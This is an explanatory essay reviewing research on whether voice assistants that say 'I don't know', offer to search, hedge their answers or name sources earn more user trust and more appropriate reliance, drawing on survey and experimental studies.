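# How saying "I don't know, shall I search?" and naming sources affect trust in voice assistants

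## The exchange and the kinds of trust it can affect

A voice assistant is a program that takes spoken requests and answers aloud, with or without a screen. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant are the best-known examples. People use them mostly for small jobs such as playing music and setting timers, but they also ask questions. When the assistant has no good answer, it can guess, answer with a warning, say it does not know, or offer to search and then name its source. Designers often claim that admitting ignorance, offering to search and naming sources make people trust the assistant more. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "trust" means, because a reply that leads users to like or believe an assistant may not help them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

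### One question, four replies

In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 accounts of voice assistant failures from 107 people who used an assistant at least weekly. One of them asked from home when the Taco Bell on Glenwood closed. The assistant said it was open until 1am, but the user drove there and found it had closed at 11:30pm.

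That sounded like a confident guess. The assistant could instead have hedged, which means giving an answer with words of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's open until 1am." It could have said "I don't know" and stopped. Or it could have said "I don't know, shall I search?", waited for a yes, and come back with "According to the restaurant's website, it closes at 11:30pm."

The last of these replies contains an admission of ignorance, an offer to search, and a source reference. The admission tells the user that the assistant does not know or cannot find the answer. Offering to search differs from searching unasked because the user decides whether the answer is worth the wait. On a screen, the source reference would be a link or a citation. In speech it is a phrase like "according to the restaurant's website", and the listener has no page to check. The three parts do not have to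 occur together. An assistant can admit ignorance and do nothing more, search without asking, or cite a source without having expressed any doubt about the answer.

### Trust and its neighbours

Researchers define trust slightly differently. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, which is about people at work, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, reviewed how people deal with automation such as autopilots and navigation systems. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. The two definitions place trust at different points in a sequence that Lee and See borrowed from social psychology,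 in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Both place trust before behaviour. For a voice assistant, trust is the user's willingness to depend on it.

Reliance means acting on what the assistant says, as the Taco Bell customer did by getting into the car. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. Conversely, a driver with both hands on the wheel may think poorly of an assistant and still act on what it says, having nothing else to consult. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which draws on interviews with students and recordings of them thinking aloud, reports that the students had little trust in AI systems but relied on them heavily, while the opposite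 was true of human experts. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge but found the AI socially easier to turn to. The study covered AI-generated responses in general, not voice assistants in particular, though ease of asking is much of a voice assistant's appeal.

Credibility and satisfaction are judgments about a single reply. Credibility is how believable the reply seems. In an account that Mayer and colleagues trace to the 1953 persuasion research of Hovland, Janis and Kelley, it depends on the speaker's expertise and whether they have a motive to lie. Satisfaction is how pleased a user is with the reply. A user might well believe an "I don't know" completely but be dissatisfied because it is useless to them.

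Appropriate reliance means relying on right answers and not on wrong ones, and it is harder to achieve and to measure than any of these. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed studies of people making decisions with advice from AI. They distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. They also explain that counting how often people follow the AI's suggestions is not enough, because if an assistant is right nine times out of ten, a user who accepts everything will do rather well without showing any judgement. Out of 729 search results, only 22 studies met their requirements, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. They conclude more broadly that measures of trust do not show whether people's reliance is appropriate.

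The restaurant question shows how these quantities can move in opposite directions. The confident guess is probably the most satisfying of the four replies when the user first hears it, because it is short and specific. The user finds it credible and mistakenly relies on it. Trust may drop later, when the user arrives and finds the restaurant closed. A bare "I don't know" leaves the user dissatisfied and perhaps doubtful of the assistant's competence, but it doesn't give them a wrong closing time to act on.

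The hedge could help or mislead the user, depending on the assistant's calibration, the match between how sure it says it is and how often it is right. The hedge helps if the assistant tends to express doubt when its answers are wrong. If it sounds just as doubtful about correct answers, the user may reject those too. Even the full exchange carries a risk. If the search finds an old listing with last year's hours, the phrase "according to" can make the user more confident in the answer without making it more correct, and the user may drive to a closed restaurant.

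### What trust questionnaires ask

Most measures of trust break it into parts, and the most influential division comes from Mayer and colleagues, who named three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is having the skills to get something done in a particular domain, so one may trust a colleague with the accounts but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the party seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable, and it includes whether the party's actions match their words. Mayer and colleagues note a parallel in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where an audience judges a speaker by intelligence, character and good will.

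The three can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor, who may be honest but know too little to help, or be capable and honest but have no particular attachment to the junior employee. An assistant that says "I don't know" could resemble the mentor who is honest but knows too little. The reply might lower a user's opinion of its ability and raise their opinion of its integrity, so an average of the two could show no change.

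Baughan and colleagues adapted the scheme to voice assistants. They had 268 people read descriptions of twelve failures and then rate their confidence in three statements, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The statement for ability was that the assistant is generally capable of responding accurately to commands; for benevolence, that it is designed to satisfy users' commands; and for integrity, that it will not cause harm. Failures could affect ability and integrity ratings differently. On average, participants rated an assistant that failed to wake up when called slightly lower on ability than one that answered incorrectly (41.2 versus 44.0), but higher on integrity (61.8 versus 53.6).

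The wording of such statements affects what they can measure. "Will not cause harm" is narrower than integrity in Mayer's sense, and it does not cover whether the assistant is candid about its limits. An assistant that declines to answer may score lower on the benevolence statement because it leaves a command unsatisfied. Baughan and colleagues also asked participants how far they would trust the assistant to play music, text a coworker or transfer money. These tasks make the stakes concrete, but participants only stated their willingness and did not transfer any money.

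In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis object on philosophical grounds that people can rely on a voice assistant but cannot properly trust it. On the accounts they draw on, trust exposes a person to betrayal and requires some commitment from the other side. A machine can let its user down, but it cannot betray them because it has taken on no obligation to act in their interest. They think people still talk about trusting assistants partly because assistants give answers without showing any degree of uncertainty, so the user has to accept or reject the whole answer.

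The objection counts against calling an assistant "trustworthy" as one would a friend, but it counts less against the experiments. Mayer's definition requires only that people *perceive* the other party as acting with volition, and Lee and See expressly allow the trusted agent to be a piece of automation. A questionnaire can record that people hold an attitude without showing that the attitude is warranted. The objection does add a reason to look at reliance directly, since a driver who acts on an assistant's answer can end up at a closed restaurant whether or not the driver's attitude counts as trust.

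### What "I don't know" can mean

An admission of ignorance is easy to confuse with other failures that sound like it. Baughan and colleagues sorted the failures they collected by the stage at which they occurred. The assistant may fail to start listening at the right moment, capture the speech incorrectly, capture it correctly but fail to work out what the user wants, or understand the request and respond wrongly. One user had a routine for waking the children that had worked before, but when the user gave the usual command, "wake up the twins", the assistant answered, "Sorry, I don't know that." Baughan and colleagues reasonably classed this as "no understanding", because the assistant had failed to connect the words with any action, rather than looked for a fact and failed to find it.

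In a safety refusal, the assistant declines because someone has judged the request harmful or forbidden, whether or not the answer is available. A person who asks for a stranger's phone number may get nothing because the assistant does not have it or because its makers do not let it give out private information. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, point out that language models produce similar replies in the two cases and that researchers have largely studied them separately. The difference matters to the person asking, because it makes sense to repeat the question after a mishearing and to look elsewhere after a real admission of ignorance. Neither step tells the user much about the honesty of an assistant that is following a rule.

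Abstention is the broader term for any withholding of an answer or advice, whatever the reason. Studies differ on whether a hedged answer counts as abstention, so two studies that report on "abstention" can be counting different replies. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested models on unanswerable questions about images and sorted the replies into attempted answers, refusals for lack of evidence, refusals on safety grounds and generic refusals that gave no clear reason. They counted a hedged answer as an attempt. The grading rules in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) also treat a hedged reply such as "Most likely red" as an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether language models hold back on questions they cannot answer, has looser rules. It lists "I am not sure" as an example of abstention, and other expressions of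 high uncertainty can also qualify. "I'm not sure, but I think it's open until 1am" would be an answer under the first two schemes and a borderline case under the third.

### How earlier assistants handled the problem

Before language models could compose an answer to almost anything, assistants handled questions they couldn't answer in cruder ways. Baughan and colleagues mention one system that asked the user an unrelated question whenever it didn't understand a request or lacked the knowledge to answer it. Commercial assistants more often read out the top search result. The designer Josh Clark complained about this in early 2017 in Big Medium's *Systems Smart Enough To Know They're Not Smart Enough*. At the time, about 15% of Google searches produced a boxed extract at the top of the page. Users could see other results below it on a screen, but Google's home speaker in effect gave the extract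 as its entire answer. Clark also described how the writer John Gruber asked Alexa for a martini recipe and got the proportions reversed, with one part gin to six of vermouth. Gruber thought "I don't know, go check Wikipedia" would have been much better than a wrong answer.

In a small test from May 2020, the leading voice assistants responded differently to the same questions. For *Voice Assistants and Cancer Screening*, by Hong, Folcarelli and colleagues, five investigators used their own phones to ask Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana whether they should get screened for each of eleven cancers. Two investigators independently assessed each assistant. A reply passed if it did not contradict the US Preventive Services Task Force guidelines and gave a starting age consistent with them.

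| Assistant | Typical response | Spoken answers that matched the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | "Hm, I don't know that" | None given |
| Siri | Web pages, with no spoken answer | None given |
| Google Assistant | Spoken answer with web pages | 64% |
| Cortana | Spoken answer with web pages | 45% |

The web pages were not much safer than the better of the two sets of spoken answers. For each of Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana, the top three links agreed with the guidelines about 70% of the time.

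Alexa gave no help with any of the eleven cancers, which makes it the worst assistant on helpfulness, but it was the best at avoiding inaccurate advice because it gave none. More than half of Cortana's spoken answers fell short of the standard. Hong and colleagues judged Alexa on helpfulness and recorded that it had been unable to understand the queries. A user could not have known this from the reply "Hm, I don't know that", which sounds like a statement about cancer screening and not about speech or language processing. In Stanford HAI's *Are Voice Assistants a Reliable Source of Health Information?* (2021), Grace Hong observed that assistants with no meaningful spoken answer offer nothing to people who are visually impaired or who lack the skill to search through websites.

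The test used one standard wording, and the investigators' search histories as medical researchers may have improved their results. The percentages describe products from 2020, and assistants have since come to rely more on language models. Most importantly, Hong and colleagues scored the replies but did not ask listeners what they thought of them, so the test cannot show whether Alexa's users trusted it more for withholding answers.

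### The claim to test

Clark proposed remedies close to the full exchange. The assistant would say when it only thinks it knows, describe its sources briefly, as a reporter would, and send complicated answers to a screen. He conceded that this assumes people will think critically once they have the right prompts. The testable design claim is that an assistant that admits ignorance, offers to search and names its source will earn more trust than one that simply answers.

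"I don't know" ought to look better than a wrong guess, at least once the user finds out about the error, but it will usually look worse than a correct answer. A fair test therefore has to cover a series of questions, including some the assistant would have answered correctly, and record what people do as well as how they feel. A well-meant feature may not help. Among the studies they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect.

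Researchers have mostly studied the parts of the exchange separately, varying expressions of uncertainty in one experiment and citations in another. They have often used text chatbots, whose answers people can reread. The separate results may not predict how the full exchange affects trust, because hearing "I don't know" might change how users respond to what follows. They might be more sceptical of the answer, or they might take the source more seriously because the assistant did not pretend to know. Finding out which requires an experiment that includes both parts.

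## Does admitting ignorance raise trust?

The usual argument for having an assistant say "I don't know" is that users cannot check most of what it tells them, but this reply shows them that the assistant does not bluff. Its other answers therefore deserve more trust, and users will presumably trust them more.

Saying "I don't know" makes an assistant's other answers more accurate, and so more deserving of trust, only if it declines a larger share of the questions it would get wrong than of those it would get right. Suppose it would get 80 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it declines 10 of the 20 it would get wrong and 4 of the 80 it would get right, it answers 86 questions and gets 76 right, which is 88%. If it declines half of each kind, it says "I don't know" far more often but gets 40 of the remaining 50 right, which is still 80%.

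Experiments can show whether users actually believe what this argument implies they should. The argument could fail at any of its steps.

### Can users check the answers?

Someone who asks a voice assistant for a closing time usually has no better source, but they may still notice when an answer sounds wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well people notice false answers in text. They had 599 people in the United States each read an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a true reply and a false one to every question, and did not warn participants that some replies were false. For example, when the question was whether American lawyers may lie on a client's behalf, the true reply was that they may not, and the false one was that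 they may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

Participants could tell true replies from false ones to some extent. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of true replies at about 3.9 and of false ones at about 3.1, still slightly above the middle of the scale. Nahar and colleagues also cite an experiment with AI-generated personas in which users accepted more than half of the made-up answers.

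The first premise is therefore roughly right, at least for general knowledge. It is probably more accurate for speech than for text, because a listener hears the answer once and cannot review it.

### Does an admission sound like candour?

When a voice assistant admits it doesn't know something, it shows only that it didn't bluff this time. The admission will reassure users about its other answers only if they take it as a sign of honesty, and they could just as easily take it as a sign of incompetence.

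The survey by Baughan and colleagues comes closest to comparing an admission with a wrong answer from a voice assistant. Participants rated the assistant's ability at 45.3 out of 100 after a "no understanding" failure and 44.0 after incorrect information, such as the wrong closing time for Taco Bell. For benevolence, the figures were 52.5 and 54.3. Neither difference was statistically significant. Integrity ratings were clearly higher after "no understanding", with a regression coefficient of 0.28. (The regression used logarithms of the ratings, so the coefficient is not a number of points.)

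This supports the second premise only weakly, because all the other failures also did better on integrity than incorrect information did. The coefficient was 0.33 when background noise drowned out the request, and 0.36 when the assistant picked the wrong meaning of an ambiguous request, as when a user asked the age of the fighter Johnny Walker and heard when the whisky company was founded. It was 0.19 even when the assistant switched itself off without responding. Switching off is not candour, so the more likely explanation is that wrong information lowers integrity ratings and almost any other failure avoids this. The integrity statement was only about causing harm, and an assistant that does nothing has little opportunity to cause any.

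"No understanding" replies, such as "Sorry, I don't know that" in response to "wake up the twins", were also not admissions of ignorance in the strict sense. Users can find such replies exasperating. One person Baughan and colleagues interviewed had asked an assistant how far away Lake Havasu was. When it apologised for not understanding, the interviewee reacted with "Why do I even use you?", but also said it worked really well for timers.

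A gain in integrity may also raise trust less than a similar gain in ability. Baughan and colleagues modelled how the ratings related to participants' willingness to trust the assistant with music, texts and money. For all three tasks, a one-point higher rating for ability was associated with about two and a half times as much additional trust as a one-point higher rating for integrity. These are survey correlations, but they suggest that users trust an assistant with a task mainly because they think it can do the task.

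People approve of admissions of ignorance when asked about them in general. At the end of their experiment, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with statements about AI systems that decline to answer. Agreement averaged 4.1 out of 5 for the statement that declining is more ethical than risking false information, and 3.7 for the statement that it is reassuring when a system acknowledges its limits instead of guessing. (The researchers reversed the scale for part of their analysis, so this reading assumes that the published averages for these items are the raw scores.) Opinion was much more divided on whether a particular refusal is a sign of integrity and whether it is a sign of failure, with both statements averaging almost exactly 3, the midpoint.

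### When the question has no answer

Children are useful for testing whether people recognise a good "I don't know", because they have to learn which questions a device could possibly answer. In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues showed 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents a series of paired smart speakers and had them choose the better one in each pair. Participants heard each reply in a synthetic voice and saw it in a speech bubble. Asked how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world, one speaker gave an exact fifteen-digit number, while the other said "I do not know" and explained that a precise answer was impossible.

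When a question was impossible to answer, older children chose the speaker that admitted ignorance more often than younger children did. Most children chose that speaker from about age 8 if the question was about the future, such as which boys' name would be most popular in three years. They chose it consistently only from about age 10 if the question asked for a number that was impossible to know. Adults preferred the speaker that admitted ignorance for both kinds of question, and their preference did not differ significantly between the two.

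Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil called this sort of admission "virtuous ignorance" in a 2016 study of human experts, and found that children began to value it at around 9. The order was different in that study, with children accepting ignorance about numbers earlier than ignorance about the future. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that children expect a machine to be extremely good at calculation but no better than a person at prediction. If so, children judge an admission partly by what they think the device should know.

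By contrast, when a question had an available answer, such as how many keys a piano normally has, children chose the speaker that admitted ignorance less than a quarter of the time. This is sensible, because the other speaker gave the right answer. But it leaves out the comparison that matters most for the design claim, between "I don't know" and a wrong answer to an answerable question, such as the Taco Bell one. When nobody can count the leaves, "I do not know because it is impossible" is in effect the correct answer, so children can choose it without any special regard for modesty.

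Children who were familiar with smart speakers appeared more willing to accept exact answers to impossible questions, especially at older ages. However, the published estimates for this result lie outside their own confidence intervals, so the reporting probably contains an error. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which young children became frustrated when a device could not answer them. Younger children tended to rephrase the question, while older ones were more willing to ask about something else.

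### Do the other answers gain credibility?

Nahar and colleagues tested the argument's conclusion directly by dividing participants into five groups. One group saw nine true and nine false replies, with no abstentions. For two groups the system declined to answer 2 of the 18 questions, and for the other two it declined 4. In each pair, one group saw only a statement that the system was unable to answer the question. The other group also saw a reason, either that the system could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

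The groups that saw the system decline to answer did not rate its remaining answers as significantly more accurate, which they should have done if people give a system credit for holding back. True replies averaged slightly lower for accuracy in the four groups that saw abstentions (3.86 to 3.92) than in the group that did not (3.98). False replies averaged between 3.05 and 3.16 with abstentions and 3.06 without. None of these differences between groups was statistically significant (p = 0.79 overall).

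Participants understood that an abstention expressed doubt. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the system's confidence about 46 points lower for abstentions than for answers. But they did not think a system that sometimes abstained was any more confident about the answers it gave. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people take an abstention as a sign of uncertainty about one question and do not infer that the system has a higher standard for answering the rest.

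They may have been right not to infer it, because half of the answers were false in every group. The researchers removed equal numbers of true and false replies to make room for the abstentions, so the system with four abstentions gave seven true replies and seven false ones. Its abstentions were therefore no reason to trust its other answers more. The experiment shows that a few abstentions do not make people believe an unreliable system. People might respond differently to an assistant that declined most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, particularly if they used it long enough to notice, but the experiment did not test this.

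The random order of the questions may also have hidden a small effect, because participants rated some answers before they had seen the system decline to answer. With two abstentions among 18 replies, about a third of the answers would on average come before the first abstention. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine how an abstention affected the answers that followed it. Even so, a large effect should have been visible in the averages.

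A cautious person can gain trust when a more confident one turns out to have been wrong. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Tenney and colleagues in which adults and children aged 5 and 6 heard conflicting information from a confident person and a cautious one. Both age groups at first trusted the confident person more. After learning that this person had previously been wrong, the adults switched to the cautious one, but the children did not. Nahar and colleagues' participants could not make such a comparison, because each of them judged a single system and learned about the false replies only at the end. If people respond to assistants as the adults did to the two speakers, admitting ignorance will raise trust most among users who have already caught another assistant confidently giving a wrong answer.

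### The cost in satisfaction

The effect of abstentions on satisfaction was much larger. The table gives Nahar and colleagues' averages on a five-point scale.

| Abstentions among 18 replies | True answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | n/a |
| 2, without a reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4, without a reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
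| 4, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants preferred false answers to no answer, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They had not been told which answers were false, so they were not necessarily choosing to be misled, and a doubtful answer at least gives the user something to work with. Still, a company that judges its assistant by how satisfied users are with each reply has a reason to make it guess. Nahar and colleagues point out that the same preference could affect training, because developers use people's ratings of replies to teach language models how to respond.

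With only two abstentions, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, still more than a point below satisfaction with a false answer. The increase may be partly because "I'm unable to answer that question" could be either an admission of ignorance or a safety refusal, and only the version with a reason makes clear which it is. With four abstentions, a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant, and the benefit was significantly smaller than with two. Participants who saw four abstentions were given each of the two reasons twice, so they may have tired of the repetition. They also had more questions go unanswered, however, and the experiment did not test the two effects separately.

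Nahar and colleagues mention earlier research in which people found brief refusals especially frustrating and responded better to refusals that redirected them. An assistant's offer to search is more like a redirection than a brief refusal.

Although participants were dissatisfied with the abstentions, their average rating of the system as a whole did not differ significantly between the five groups. They rated it after the 18 questions on 13 items, including how competent, trustworthy and reliable it was and whether they intended to use it again. Nahar and colleagues combined all the items into one score, so a gain in perceived honesty could have cancelled out a loss in perceived competence. Combining them was partly justified, because participants who rated the system highly on one item tended to rate it highly on the rest. The simplest reading is that a few abstentions among 18 replies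 did not change trust in the system much.

This average combines people who responded differently depending on their need for closure, psychologists' term for a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Participants with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above the average) rated the system that always answered higher overall, by 0.41 points, than the systems that sometimes declined. Participants with an average or low need for closure showed no significant difference in their ratings.

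Each abstention lowered satisfaction by about the same amount among people with a high need for closure as among everyone else, and only their opinion of the system differed. These users most favour an assistant that always answers, but they are also more likely to believe its mistakes, because they were somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for true and false answers differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure.

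### Do people take more of the advice that follows?

Ratings don't show what people do with the next answer they receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, using written advice on personal finance. Their 455 participants made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. For each one, they picked an option, read a message from an AI adviser, and then kept or changed their choice. Each decision had two good options, so when a participant chose one, the adviser could still recommend the other.

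Wolczynski and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two advisers. One gave advice on all eight decisions. The other gave the message "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. For the last two decisions, both advisers behaved identically, always recommending a good option that the participant had not chosen. The researchers counted how often participants switched to it.

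Before they started, participants with the selective adviser read that it would make recommendations when its input would be beneficial. The researchers instead chose the two unanswered decisions at random. This kept the quality of the advice the same for both groups, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the experience of using a selective adviser. It also made the announced policy untrue. The message did not admit ignorance, because it gave no reason for the missing advice, and the policy concerned the usefulness of advice, not gaps in the adviser's knowledge. The experiment therefore tests abstention in general, along with a favourable explanation of it.

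The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Wolczynski and colleagues classed the 115 participants who rated themselves highest as experts, whether or not they had a professional qualification.

| Participants | Adviser that always advised | Selective adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted | −5.3 points |

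The best-supported finding is that experts and non-experts responded differently (p = 0.016 after adjusting for factors such as participants' initial confidence, and p = 0.027 without adjustment). The fall among non-experts was not significant by itself, so it does not show that abstention put them off. The rise among experts is less certain than the table suggests, with a p-value of about 0.07 when calculated from the standard errors in the unadjusted model. The result also depends somewhat on who counts as an expert. The difference between the groups was not significant when Wolczynski and colleagues used a lower threshold for expertise, and it grew when they used a higher one.

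The selective adviser seems to have prevented a decline in experts' acceptance of advice rather than increased it. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at decisions where an expert's first choice was poor, before and after the two advisers began to behave differently. Acceptance was similar at first, at 60.6% with the selective adviser and 56.7% with the other. Later it was 67.2% with the selective adviser, which was not a significant rise, but only 41.4% with the adviser that always gave advice. The later difference between the two was significant. This was an exploratory analysis of 182 decisions, so the exact percentages are fairly uncertain.

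The experts may have behaved as they did because the selective adviser's advice was rarer and so seemed more credible and valuable. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this by asking participants how confident they were in each recommendation. The selective adviser did not raise experts' confidence significantly more than everyone else's (p = 0.49), and its effect on non-experts' confidence was, if anything, negative. People can accept more advice from a system without finding it any more credible.

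Wolczynski and colleagues prefer an explanation based on effort. People who are sure of their own judgement have to decide each time whether to give way to the adviser, which becomes tiring. Experts reported less mental burden with the selective adviser (2.14 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), while other participants reported no difference. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers estimate that the reduction in burden raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference. They also measured burden after the decisions, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

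Disagreement may also have annoyed participants. The adviser that always gave advice disagreed with them about three times in the first six decisions, while the selective adviser did so about once. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later. But only 55 experts used the adviser that always gave advice, so this check could have missed a moderate effect.

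Accepting more advice did no harm in this experiment because the advice was always sound. Experts with the selective adviser seemed to make better final choices as a result. If an assistant is sometimes wrong, the same willingness to follow its later advice could lead people to over-rely on it. Testing whether people rely on advice appropriately would require including some bad advice.

### Why the results differ

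Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. A user can be annoyed when an assistant declines to answer once, yet think no worse of it and treat its next answer as before. This is roughly what happened in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. The higher integrity ratings in the voice survey do not contradict this, since they concern whether an assistant will cause harm. Only Wolczynski and colleagues recorded what people did with later advice, and they found that behaviour changed without a corresponding change in confidence.

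The results also depend on what the user would have got instead. In the voice survey, the alternative was a known wrong answer, since participants learned from the description what happened when the user drove to the restaurant. Nahar and colleagues' participants compared abstentions with false answers that had not yet been exposed. The children compared "I do not know" with either an absurdly exact number or a correct answer, and for the financial advisers the alternative was sound advice. Abstaining does well against a known error and badly against an answer that might be right. This is awkward for designers, because users notice every "I don't know" immediately but would discover only some of the errors it prevents. Hedged answers give the user both an answer and a warning, so people may respond to them quite differently.

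How often an assistant declines to answer also matters, but the experiments cover only a narrow range. Nahar and colleagues' system declined 11% or 22% of questions, and the selective financial adviser withheld advice on two of eight decisions. Abstaining more often made no significant difference to how people rated Nahar and colleagues' system overall, but it reduced the benefit of giving a reason. Neither experiment tested anything like Alexa's performance in the 2020 cancer screening test, when it answered no questions. At that rate a user could reasonably stop asking, however honest each reply was. Both experiments also lasted less than about twenty minutes, too short to show whether declining to answer eventually improves an assistant's reputation.

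Finally, participants' need for closure, confidence in their own expertise and age all changed how they responded to an assistant that did not answer. Wolczynski and colleagues warn that a trial on a mixed group could show no average effect even if abstention made some users more receptive and others less so. They suggest using a few questions about expertise to adjust how often the system abstains for each user. That would be harder with a shared speaker, which may give a confident adult and a six-year-old the same reply to the same question.

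## Answers given with words of doubt

If a voice assistant is asked about a restaurant and says "I'm not sure, but I think it's open until 1am", the user must decide how far to rely on that closing time. They could drive there anyway, phone first, or eat somewhere else. If the assistant says "I don't know", they only have to decide whether to look elsewhere.

A hedged answer can be more useful than saying "I don't know", provided the assistant is well calibrated and users treat hedged answers more cautiously than plain ones.

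### What hedging does to people's answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with written answers. The researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had collected these replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and chose four that were right and four that were wrong. Participants could consult any other source.

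One group saw only plain replies. In two other groups, half of the replies, chosen at random, opened with words of doubt instead of "Yes" or "No". One of these groups saw first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal doubt, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI replies.

| Measure | Plain replies | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
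|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | n/a |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Compared with the plain group, people who saw first-person doubt were less confident in the system's answers, less likely to agree with them and less willing to use the system, but their own answers were more accurate. All four differences were statistically significant. On average, belief in the system's trustworthiness, a combined measure of ability, benevolence and integrity, hardly changed.

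The hedges improved accuracy even though they were placed at random and so didn't indicate which answers were wrong. A likely reason is that people relied heavily on the plain replies. When the AI was wrong, only 33.0% of the plain group's answers were correct, compared with 64.7% for people without AI, so almost any reason to be wary would have helped. Participants in the first-person group said they had used the AI's answer for 57.4% of hedged replies and 73.2% of unhedged ones, and they reported doing more internet searches of their own when the reply was hedged. People without AI were still the most accurate.

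### "I'm not sure" and "it's unclear"

Kim and colleagues describe the effects of impersonal doubt ("it's unclear") as weaker than those of first-person doubt ("I'm not sure"), and impersonal doubt did not differ significantly from plain replies on any measure. However, the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other in agreement, confidence or accuracy, only in willingness to use the system, which was lower with first-person doubt. The experiment is therefore better evidence that first-person doubt has an effect than that impersonal doubt has none.

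An exploratory breakdown suggests that the two wordings may work differently. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

| Wording | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Impersonal doubt had a larger effect, both helpful and harmful, than first-person doubt on the reply it accompanied. But when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group was correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the impersonal group and 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. First-person doubt may have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers.

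Participants' explanations fit this reading. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. "I'm not sure" draws attention to the speaker, while "it's unclear" draws attention to the subject. If the difference is real, first-person doubt suits an assistant that people trust too much in general, and impersonal doubt suits one that can identify its weak answers. However, Kim and colleagues did not test the difference directly, and Nahar and colleagues did not find that unanswered questions similarly led people to doubt the answers around them.

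### When lower trust is an improvement

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users act on 75% of its plain answers and 25% of its hedged ones. They rate their trust at 4 out of 5 after a plain answer and 2 after a hedged one. The assistant could hedge none of its answers or 20 of them. Of those 20, 16 will be wrong if it is good at identifying its likely errors, but only 4 if it hedges at random.

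| | No hedges | 20 well-placed hedges | 20 random hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Right answers used, out of 80 | 60 | 58 | 52 |
| Wrong answers used, out of 20 | 15 | 7 | 13 |
| Appropriate decisions (right answers used, wrong ones ignored), out of 100 | 65 | 71 | 59 |

Well-placed and random hedges lower average trust by the same amount, but well-placed hedges raise the number of appropriate decisions from 65 to 71, while random hedges make decisions worse. Users act on 65 answers in both cases, so researchers could not distinguish good hedging from bad with a trust questionnaire or by counting how often people follow the assistant.

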